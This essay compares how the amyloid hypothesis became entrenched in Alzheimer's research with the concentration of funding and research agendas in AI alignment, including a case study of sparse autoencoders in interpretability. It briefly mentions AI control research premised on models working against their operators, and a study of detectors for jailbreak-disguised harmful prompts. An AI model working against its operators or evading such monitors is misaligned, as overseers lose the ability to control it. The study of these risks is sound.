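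Greenberg's result shows how a belief about amyloid can spread beyond its evidence in a small field with few critics, even if nobody fakes anything. A researcher who had read only the papers usually cited would honestly have believed that the evidence was one-sided. The result does not carry over directly to Alzheimer's disease, where Daly and colleagues found that papers critical of amyloid were cited more often than supportive ones.

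### What reviewers do with new ideas

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report an experiment they ran in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 reviewers 15 of 150 short proposals, without revealing who had written them. The resulting 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs were enough to separate a reviewer's reaction from the quality of the proposal.

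Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave higher scores to proposals that were a little new, but marked down the most novel ones. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, by up to 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. The researchers think experts notice more flaws in work they know well, and misjudge ideas that do not fit what they have learned. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests. But they could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that very novel proposals may really be worse on average.

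The economist Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied nearly 100,000 NIH grant applications, whose reviewers knew the applicants' names. NIH review panels have permanent and temporary members with similar qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. Li used this difference to measure bias. Applicants were more likely to get funding if permanent members had cited their work than if the same number of temporary members had, even when the research was equally good. This suggests that influential reviewers favour work related to their own.

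Li also found that the same reviewers were better at telling good projects from bad ones in their own area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so a panel from outside the subject would probably choose worse projects. This counts against the simplest reform, removing amyloid researchers from panels on Alzheimer's disease. However, Li judged quality by later publications and citations. If most of a field believes in amyloid, a good amyloid paper will get more citations than an equally good paper on viruses, so this measure could miss a bias that the whole field shares.

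### Lotteries and golden tickets

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals, sometimes fund the best directly, and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among proposals near the funding line that reviewers cannot separate.

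A lottery makes sense if reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals, and there is evidence that they cannot. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications in panels modelled on the agency's own, and found essentially no agreement between reviewers on the same application. But *Big names or big ideas* (2015), by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, found that among more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed these data in 2016 and found that scores predicted productivity poorly among grants in the top fifth, where most funding decisions now fall.

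How much a lottery helps an unpopular idea depends on how strict the first stage is. Suppose NIH put every proposal that scored 30 or better into a draw and funded half of them. The earlier proposal with eleven 2s and one 8, which scores 25, would then have a 50% chance of funding instead of none. But if a third of the panel gave a proposal an 8 and the rest gave it a 2, it would score 40 and never reach the draw. The lottery would therefore weaken a single opponent's veto but would not help a proposal that conflicts with a belief many reviewers share.

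Researchers have mostly measured whether applicants accept grant lotteries. In a survey published in 2020, 63% of the Explorer Grant applicants who responded supported the lottery and 25% opposed it, but only 40% wanted lotteries for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed the time they spent on their application, despite hopes that it would save them time. The British Academy, which began a partial lottery for small grants in 2022, has reported a wider range of applicants and winners. There is much less evidence on whether lotteries lead to better or more original science.

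A golden ticket lets one enthusiastic reviewer fund a proposal that the others dislike. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment programme, where reviewers do not know the applicants' names. Itzhaki might have won funding in 2004 under such a rule, since one of her reviewers gave her top marks.

Suppose one reviewer in ten would use a ticket to fund a good proposal about viruses. If all 12 members of a panel have a ticket, the chance that at least one would fund such a proposal is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). But if the panel can fund only 20 proposals, 12 tickets would account for more than half of them. With two tickets per panel, the chance falls to 19%, but an idea that loses every vote would have no chance without tickets.

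A reviewer might use a golden ticket to fund a friend or a hopeless project. Hiding applicants' names makes favoritism harder, though reviewers in a small field can often guess who applied. Golden tickets are meant to find rare successes, so a few years of small grants is too little evidence to judge how well they have worked.

### Money set aside for other ideas

A funder can also reserve part of its budget for rival theories, so that they do not have to compete with the dominant theory for that money. But a reserved fund will change little if the usual reviewers apply their usual standards, as they did when they refused Itzhaki a Zenith Fellowship. Arthur's model suggests that the fund could also fail by being too small to make anyone switch.

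The best evidence on risk-taking comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that chooses people rather than theories. It supports scientists for five years or more, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 of its investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on shorter NIH grants. The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had about a third more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment.

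The extra flops suggest that these scientists took more risks. But the institute didn't choose them at random, and it is good at picking people who are about to do well. It also pays generously, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from freedom and how much from money.

### Stopping rules

Reserved money gives rival hypotheses a chance, and a stopping rule limits how long the dominant hypothesis can go on failing. Under such a rule, its supporters state in advance what result would make them give it up. It is hard to decide how many failures to allow. The earlier example assumed that amyloid has a 50% chance of being the right target and that, if it is, each drug has a 20% chance of working.

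| Failed drugs in a row | Chance that this happens even if the idea is right | Remaining chance that the idea is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% |

Funders who stopped after five failures would abandon a correct idea a third of the time. Waiting for ten failures would lower this risk to one in nine, but funders could waste twice as much on a wrong idea. If funders had counted every failed amyloid drug and stopped at five, they would have given up in 2012, ten years before lecanemab's successful trial.

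But some of those drugs, such as tarenflurbil, never properly tested the idea, so a sensible rule would count only drugs that did what their makers intended. In 2012, that rule would have allowed another antibody trial only if the drug had already been shown to remove most of the plaque, which would have ruled out several of the expensive failures that followed.

The drug company AstraZeneca adopted something similar after a period of poor results. From 2011 its teams had to show, among other things, that they had good evidence for a target and that the drug reached it, and managers rewarded them for stopping weak projects. In 2018 the company reported that the share of its drug candidates that completed Phase 3 had risen from 4% to 19%. These figures come from the company's own before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Such a rule also favours targets that already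 have good evidence, which could put new theories at a disadvantage.

Academic journals have a milder version, the registered report. Editors review the question and methods and accept the paper before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, but that probably explains only part of the gap. In Daly's sample, 89% of the papers that tested the amyloid hypothesis reported support for it. The main drawback of registered reports is that researchers must wait for reviewers before they can start.

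### Experiments designed by opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say beforehand which results would count against each side. A recent one tested two theories of consciousness. According to the first, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. According to the second, consciousness depends on a highly connected region at the back. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and independent laboratories tested them on 256 people using three methods of recording brain activity.

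The team, the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Nature* in 2025, about seven years after planning began. Some predictions of each theory failed. The broadcasting theory's supporters had expected a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but it was mostly missing. Supporters of the other theory had expected lasting synchronised activity at the back, but the researchers did not find it. Neither side gave up its theory, and after the first results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience. The project left a public record of which predictions had failed, which makes it harder for either side to claim later that it expected these results.

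Lilly is already running a trial of donanemab in people without symptoms, so most of the cost of such a test in Alzheimer's research has been paid. Supporters and critics of the amyloid hypothesis need only agree now, in writing, on how much slowing of decline each side expects and how small a benefit would change its mind.

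## How concentrated are money and prestige in AI alignment research?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Some researchers try to improve the training that shapes a model's behaviour. Others work on scalable oversight, which means helping people judge answers and plans that are too long or difficult to check unaided. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how it produces its outputs. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Researchers on AI control assume that a model might work against its operators, and design monitoring and restrictions to limit the harm if it does. A smaller group works on theory, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals. AI safety is a broader term that also covers misuse and security.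 Most published figures are for safety as a whole, because few funders report alignment separately.

Most grants for AI alignment research come from private donors rather than a public agency like NIH. These donors expect to give about $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026, roughly half of what NIH spent on dementia in 2024. One funder provides more than all the others combined.

### The largest funder's share

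That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and are expected to give in 2026. The shares in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share |
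|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
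| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Economists often summarise such shares as the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. By that measure, the field had the equivalent of 1.8 funders in 2025 and will have 3.0 in 2026 if every funder gives the amount projected in the table.

Some of the expected sums are doubtful. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers other causes, such as animal welfare. If Coefficient gives $1 billion and the others give only half of the amounts in the table, Coefficient's share will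 be 70%, almost the same as in 2025.

The 2025 share is also approximate, because the $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general and Coefficient's public database omits some of its AI grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security, and training people for the field. Using that figure lowers Coefficient's share only to 69%.

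Some of the money listed under other names also comes from Moskovitz. In 2026 he is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round, and he offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. But Coefficient's staff do not choose those grants. SFF used twelve part-time recommenders and Lightcone Commons has fifteen confirmed evaluators, so many more people help decide how this money is spent.

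Some people help choose grants for more than one funder. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences on its safety programme. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, one of the four smaller funders, and evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons.

### How Coefficient chooses

Coefficient has 43 staff on teams that focus on AI. It finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. At NIH, a single low score could sink a proposal that the rest of the panel admired, whereas a typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This resembles the golden tickets that some science funders have tried, and it should help unusual ideas. But a researcher who cannot interest anyone at Coefficient has no other funder of similar size to try.

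Coefficient can also move quickly. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, took six weeks. Itzhaki, by contrast, spent years applying for money to study herpes and Alzheimer's disease. A quick decision leaves less time for outside criticism, though Coefficient's staff may already know the field well enough not to need it.

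Outsiders have a harder time seeing why Coefficient turns a project down. *GiveWell for AI Safety*, a post by a prospective donor, criticizes Open Philanthropy for sharing too little about its grantmaking. It cites the director of a rejected advocacy group, who did not know what criteria the funder used. Itzhaki, by contrast, received her reviewers' scores and comments, and others know about them because she did.

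Funders also rule out some projects for reasons other than quality. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient's staff acknowledged that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, was not well placed to support some areas and organisations. Researchers can go elsewhere if a funder with a tenth of the money avoids their subject, but if that funder has more than half, they may have to give up or find a much smaller sum.

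Counting grants instead of dollars makes the field look much less concentrated. Manifund's database, Trace, covers more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants to newcomers, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, totalling only $9.15 million. Resolution's grant is about 17 times that total. Counting drug trials made Alzheimer's research look less concentrated in the same way.

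Some organisations have several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research group's supporters. Resolution, however, is starting with Coefficient as its only funder. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how many people it hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution will pass on a small part of the grant to researchers elsewhere, so more people will decide who gets funded, though the money will still come from Coefficient.

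### Government programmes

The main public programme devoted to alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in the summer of 2025. It began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth. AISI also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as backers. The project gives researchers a new place to apply for funding, but some of its money comes from AI companies and philanthropies that already fund the field.

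More public money is coming. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money is for research, technical standards and testing new AI systems, so only part of it is likely to go to alignment. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control and related subjects. Programmes like these matter most to academics, who may have no contacts among the private funders.

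### Inside the AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ alignment researchers, and they decide internally what those people work on. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, across 67 active organisations. It estimates that 40 of them worked at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together 14% of the total, and that 50 worked at AISI.

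The company figures are probably too low. The author estimated them from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and said they might be underestimates. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The boundary between safety work and product development is also unclear, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing both.

Even less is known about computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and press reports said the team had never received the full amount. None of the three companies regularly publishes how much of its computing power goes to alignment, so outsiders cannot work out the companies' share of total spending.

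As a rough estimate, if each company researcher costs $2 million a year, half in pay and half in computing power, the three companies would spend $170 million a year on 85 people. That is less than a third of what the philanthropies in the table gave in 2025. With 300 people, the companies would spend $600 million, more than all of those philanthropies together. Coefficient's 72% is its share of known philanthropic grants, so its share of all alignment spending could be far lower.

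### One funder, many agendas

A field's dominant funder can support several different ideas. Resolution works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is known for its work on control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. In 2025 Coefficient invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research, with about $40 million available, according to *Coefficient Giving* (2026), an entry on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries.

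Open Philanthropy's grants were less evenly spread in 2024 than in 2025. Longterm Wiki reports that 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, leaving about $9 million for everything else. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, published by the news publication Transformer, used a different method and reached a similar figure, estimating that Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight that year. Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

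Coefficient's 2024 total for technical safety, security and training people was $168 million, 14 times Transformer's figure. As with amyloid, the answer depends heavily on what is counted. By any of these counts, little money went to alignment in the narrow sense. A single grant to Resolution in 2026 was 13 times Transformer's estimate for all of 2024. Like Kitcher's laboratory director, Coefficient can move many researchers to a new approach at once, for better or worse.

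Counts of people and papers also show a spread of agendas. The table compares the 604 researchers in the 2025 staff estimate with 2,328 AI safety papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model sorted the papers using their titles and abstracts.

| Agenda | Researchers in 2025 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 (20%) | 657 (28%) |
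| Evaluations | 100 (17%) | 55 (2%) |
| Control | 11 (2%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Agent foundations | 8 (1%) | 27 (1%) |
| Other or mixed | 363 (60%) | 1,580 (68%) |

Interpretability is the largest agenda in both columns, but well short of a majority. Its share of researchers is uncertain because the staff estimate puts each organisation in only one category. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability, although many work on other things, and all 30 of Google DeepMind's as miscellaneous. Evaluations look much bigger in the first column partly because the estimate counts everyone at AISI as an evaluator, while the second column includes only papers on dangerous abilities. The other papers include 457 on training methods, 298 on making models robust to deliberately misleading inputs, and 164 on scalable oversight.

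The conference papers also suggest that most researchers who publish on safety do not depend on the specialist funders. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total, and the next philanthropic funder appears in 10. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder. This count will have missed some links, and many of the other papers concern problems that alignment researchers would consider marginal. Still, a university scientist with an ordinary research post can work on interpretability without funding from Coefficient.

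### How researchers gain standing

Many people enter the field through a fellowship, spending a few months on a project with an established researcher. The best known, MATS, takes more than 100 people a year, and 78% of its alumni work in alignment, according to Longterm Wiki. Anthropic's own fellowship pays $2,100 a week, and more than 40% of its fellows become full-time hires. These figures are rough, and people who win competitive fellowships might well have found such jobs anyway.

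Through mentoring and advising, a few dozen senior people can influence far more research than they do themselves. Mentors help choose the fellows and usually shape their projects, and a paper written with a well-known mentor helps a fellow get the next job. Some former fellows later become mentors. MATS led 48 of the conference papers on safety, more than any other institution. Google DeepMind led 42, but its researchers were authors on 107, partly because they often advise people elsewhere.

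Some of them also give out money. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four people, including Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd of MATS, gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an interpretability group. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution. Manifund gives one reason to let individuals fund projects on their own judgement, which is that a small grant from the right people can help a group survive long enough to attract a large one. But someone who does not know any of these people will find it harder to get a first grant like this.

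Companies also control access to the strongest models. Anyone can study the internal workings of an open-weight model, whose learned numbers are all public. With most of the leading commercial models, outsiders can only send questions and read the answers, unless the company gives them special access. Employees can study a new model months before its release, with far more computing power than a university could afford. This helps them publish striking results first, and gives ambitious people another reason to join.

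Pay has a similar effect. Resolution says it pays much more than academics and nonprofit staff usually earn but cannot match the shares that leading AI companies offer. But people do move the other way. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project, and now leads Resolution. Coefficient is also encouraging company staff to leave and start new organisations, for which it offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

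Alignment researchers publish much of their work on blogs and on two forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as well as at conferences. This is why the conference count includes only nine papers on control, although Coefficient recommended $70 million for Redwood. Unlike Itzhaki, an alignment researcher with an unpopular idea can post it the same day without finding a willing journal, and critics can reply in public within hours.

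Getting people to read it is harder. Readers on both forums vote on posts, and votes from users with a long record of popular contributions count for more. Grantmakers and company researchers read these forums, so a popular post can lead to a job or a grant. Anonymous peer review has its own biases, as the experiments on grant reviewers showed, but it at least requires a few people to read work by someone they have never heard of.

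### Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could change the field's funding more than anything Coefficient has done. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of donations. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees had pledged shares worth about $23 billion, which the company will match with up to three shares for each one pledged. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, or $112 billion at the listing price, though these pledges are not legally binding.

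Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare are hoping for a share. Excluding the founders' pledges, the total was about $144 billion at the 23 November share price. If donors spent that evenly over ten years, 7% of each year's spending would match Coefficient's current $1 billion a year.

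Most of the money will not arrive soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money already set aside for charity and have no deadline for paying it out. The value of these gifts depends on a share price that moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading.

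Of the three sources, the employees could do the most to spread funding decisions among more people, since about half of the staff take part in the donation programme and can disagree with one another. One of them might pay for an agenda that every grantmaker at Coefficient had rejected. There are only seven founders, and the Public Benefit Fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, which has yet to explain in detail how the fund will be run.

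But few employees have time to investigate research proposals, and many will ask for advice. Longview already advises wealthy donors, and Coefficient appointed a new head for its own advisory service in October 2026. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post about a new public database of funding opportunities, predicts that established funders will absorb much of the new money. It notes that these funders are best suited to large grants, past grantees and projects already in their networks. The database is meant to help everyone else. In its first funding round, 33 of 581 applicants shared $1 million.

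Coefficient is also preparing the field for the new donors. It wants organisations to grow now so they can use more money later, which is sensible because hiring takes time. As a result, when the new donors decide where to give, many of the largest and best-prepared organisations will be ones Coefficient chose.

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience team, which covers model safety as well as biological and cyber threats. Only three members have been publicly named, and the team has no application process for safety research. If the team gives $250 million in 2026, the field will gain a large new source of money but very few new people to decide where it goes.

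Much of the new money would also come from people with a financial interest in the companies that alignment researchers study. A group that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous behaviour could soon have hundreds of potential new donors, nearly all of whom own Anthropic shares. Some funders have tried to avoid such conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no stake in businesses affected by the policies it funds.

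## Could one alignment agenda become entrenched in the same way?

The amyloid hypothesis became entrenched in steps. The inherited mutations persuaded many researchers early on, and those researchers built mouse models, scans and antibodies around amyloid. Supporters came to fill the panels that judged other people's proposals. Researchers came to use plaque as a stand-in for the disease, and after each failed drug someone argued that the trial had not been a fair test of the hypothesis. Interpretability is the largest agenda in alignment, and one of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, has gone through several of these steps in about three years.

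### An early result and the tools built on it

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Interpretability researchers at first tried to find out what each neuron responded to. In one image-recognition network, some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit in the same network in which a signal for cars appeared to spread into neurons that otherwise detected dogs.

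Superposition became the popular explanation. A network could represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many unrelated patterns. If networks work this way, studying neurons one at a time is nearly hopeless.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns from the activations of the first, meaning the numbers inside one of its layers. It turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, then uses *f* to make a copy of *x*, written *x̂*. In a common version, training minimises this sum:

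‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first part penalises a poor copy. The second penalises non-zero entries in *f*, so most of them end up at zero. λ sets the balance between the two parts. If the network stores concepts as overlapping patterns, with only a few active at once, giving each concept its own entry should produce the lowest total penalty. But the formula has no term for concepts, so researchers have to look at the entries and judge whether they match concepts.

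In 2023 researchers at Anthropic tried this on a small language model, and many entries did look like concepts, including one that seemed to stand for God. Scott Alexander recalls in *The Story So Far* that "tens of millions of dollars poured into the field". Google DeepMind released ready-made autoencoders for its Gemma models, and the website Neuronpedia let anyone browse their entries. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, offered an interface for adjusting a model's behaviour.

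Researchers who wanted to work on autoencoders could now start at once, while those with a different idea might have to build the tools first. Mice with human APP genes had given amyloid researchers the same advantage. This part of the parallel is close and well supported. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that few of today's interpretability tools are built on neurons.

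### Supporters report that the tool disappoints

An early critic, Bushnaq (2024), pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that autoencoders copied activations badly and that the usual way of scoring them hid this. Researchers would replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy, measure how much worse the model became at predicting text, and compare this drop in performance with the drop from replacing the activations with zeros.

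Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the copy and 12 with zeros. The autoencoder has then recovered 9.5 of the 10 points lost with zeros, or 95%. Yet the remaining half point can be a huge loss, because a good model needs much more computing power to improve even slightly. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders usually made a model no better than one trained with a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had worked on autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. So did Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, though he still expected the tool to be useful.

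The next criticism was about whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs helped to detect known concepts in a model's activations, and found that they did not consistently beat simple methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe how promising results kept disappearing once they looked for a strong method to compare against, and add, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" They also suspected that how accurately an SAE copied activations was a poor guide to its usefulness, which would make the training objective a bad surrogate endpoint.

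In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team published its own negative results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors for harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 others, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks, for testing. The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The others used entries from an autoencoder.

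| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder entry | Could not fit even the training examples | Much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder entries | Good | Distinctly worse |
| Entries from an autoencoder retrained on chats | Good | Closed about half the gap |

A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, so the reconstruction had apparently lost relevant information. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field was "over-invested in them", but did not call them useless. Autoencoders had helped the researchers notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, which the researchers fixed before the comparison. They acknowledge that the fix may have helped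 the linear probe too.

Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and Kantamneni's, so the two are not fully independent. But other groups had found similar problems when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove information from them.

### Were the failures explained away?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better detectors, because a detector limited to a few concepts would not necessarily handle new prompts better. He thought the result was weaker evidence against autoencoders than against the guess that limiting the concepts would help. This resembles the argument that a failed antibody had not tested the amyloid hypothesis. But Marks also argued that when simple methods do better, researchers should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, whereas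 few defenders of amyloid responded to a failed drug by doubting the larger programme.

Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failures, not just this one. He wrote that if autoencoders were so good, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

A second defence is that the tool has a narrower use. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are poor at acting on concepts people already know but good at discovering ones they don't. This argument fits the existing results but was made after them, so researchers still need to test whether autoencoders reveal things that simpler methods miss. So far the evidence is mixed. DeepMind's team found them helpful for spotting odd patterns in its data, while Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without them. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described them as "a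 valuable tool".

More basic checks came later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several methods, including autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known concepts and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. A test like this needs no access to a company's models, so someone could have run it before autoencoders became popular.

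### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the original reason for using autoencoders. Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, had misread the founding evidence, a circuit from 2020. The car signal in that circuit did spread into dog neurons, but no later neuron used the combination to recover it. The original paper showed no other such circuit, and Cammarata knows of none published since. When he retrained the same kind of network with ordinary improvements to its design, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer, compared with almost none before.

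Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, if positive and negative outputs count separately. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Better tools and newer models explain some of the increase, but the estimate also depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He considers these reasonable extensions of one job. A sceptic could object that a patient enough researcher can connect almost any two things this way.

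Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, illustrate the difficulty with a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron has two unrelated functions when judged by what activates it, but only one when judged by what it contributes. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This supports Cammarata, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times.

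Goodfire, where Cammarata works, published more detailed evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the relevant neuron activations in another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also accept that some neurons mix concepts. Eighteen days later, inneratom-ai (2026) reported the same kind of test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the number it needed rose about twentyfold, so a large model could still be very hard to interpret.

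Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in neurons but some in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. If she is right, autoencoders may have been the wrong tool for neurons but still be useful elsewhere.

The revived approach has not yet passed the test that damaged the case for autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons do have the advantage of needing no training.

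### Herding, correction or both?

Many researchers adopted sparse autoencoders before anyone had shown that they beat simpler tools, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted in early 2025 that there were "surprisingly few negative results". Researchers may have run few hard tests or left failures unpublished, which could also explain the mostly supportive results in Daly's sample of amyloid papers.

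But the correction was quick. DeepMind's team cut back its work on autoencoders about a year and a half after Anthropic's 2023 paper, whereas Karran and Hardy's equally blunt review of amyloid drugs came 22 years after the hypothesis got its name. The people who turned against autoencoders had helped popularise them, and they lost little by criticising them. Goodfire also gave up a product, withdrawing its demonstration by February 2026.

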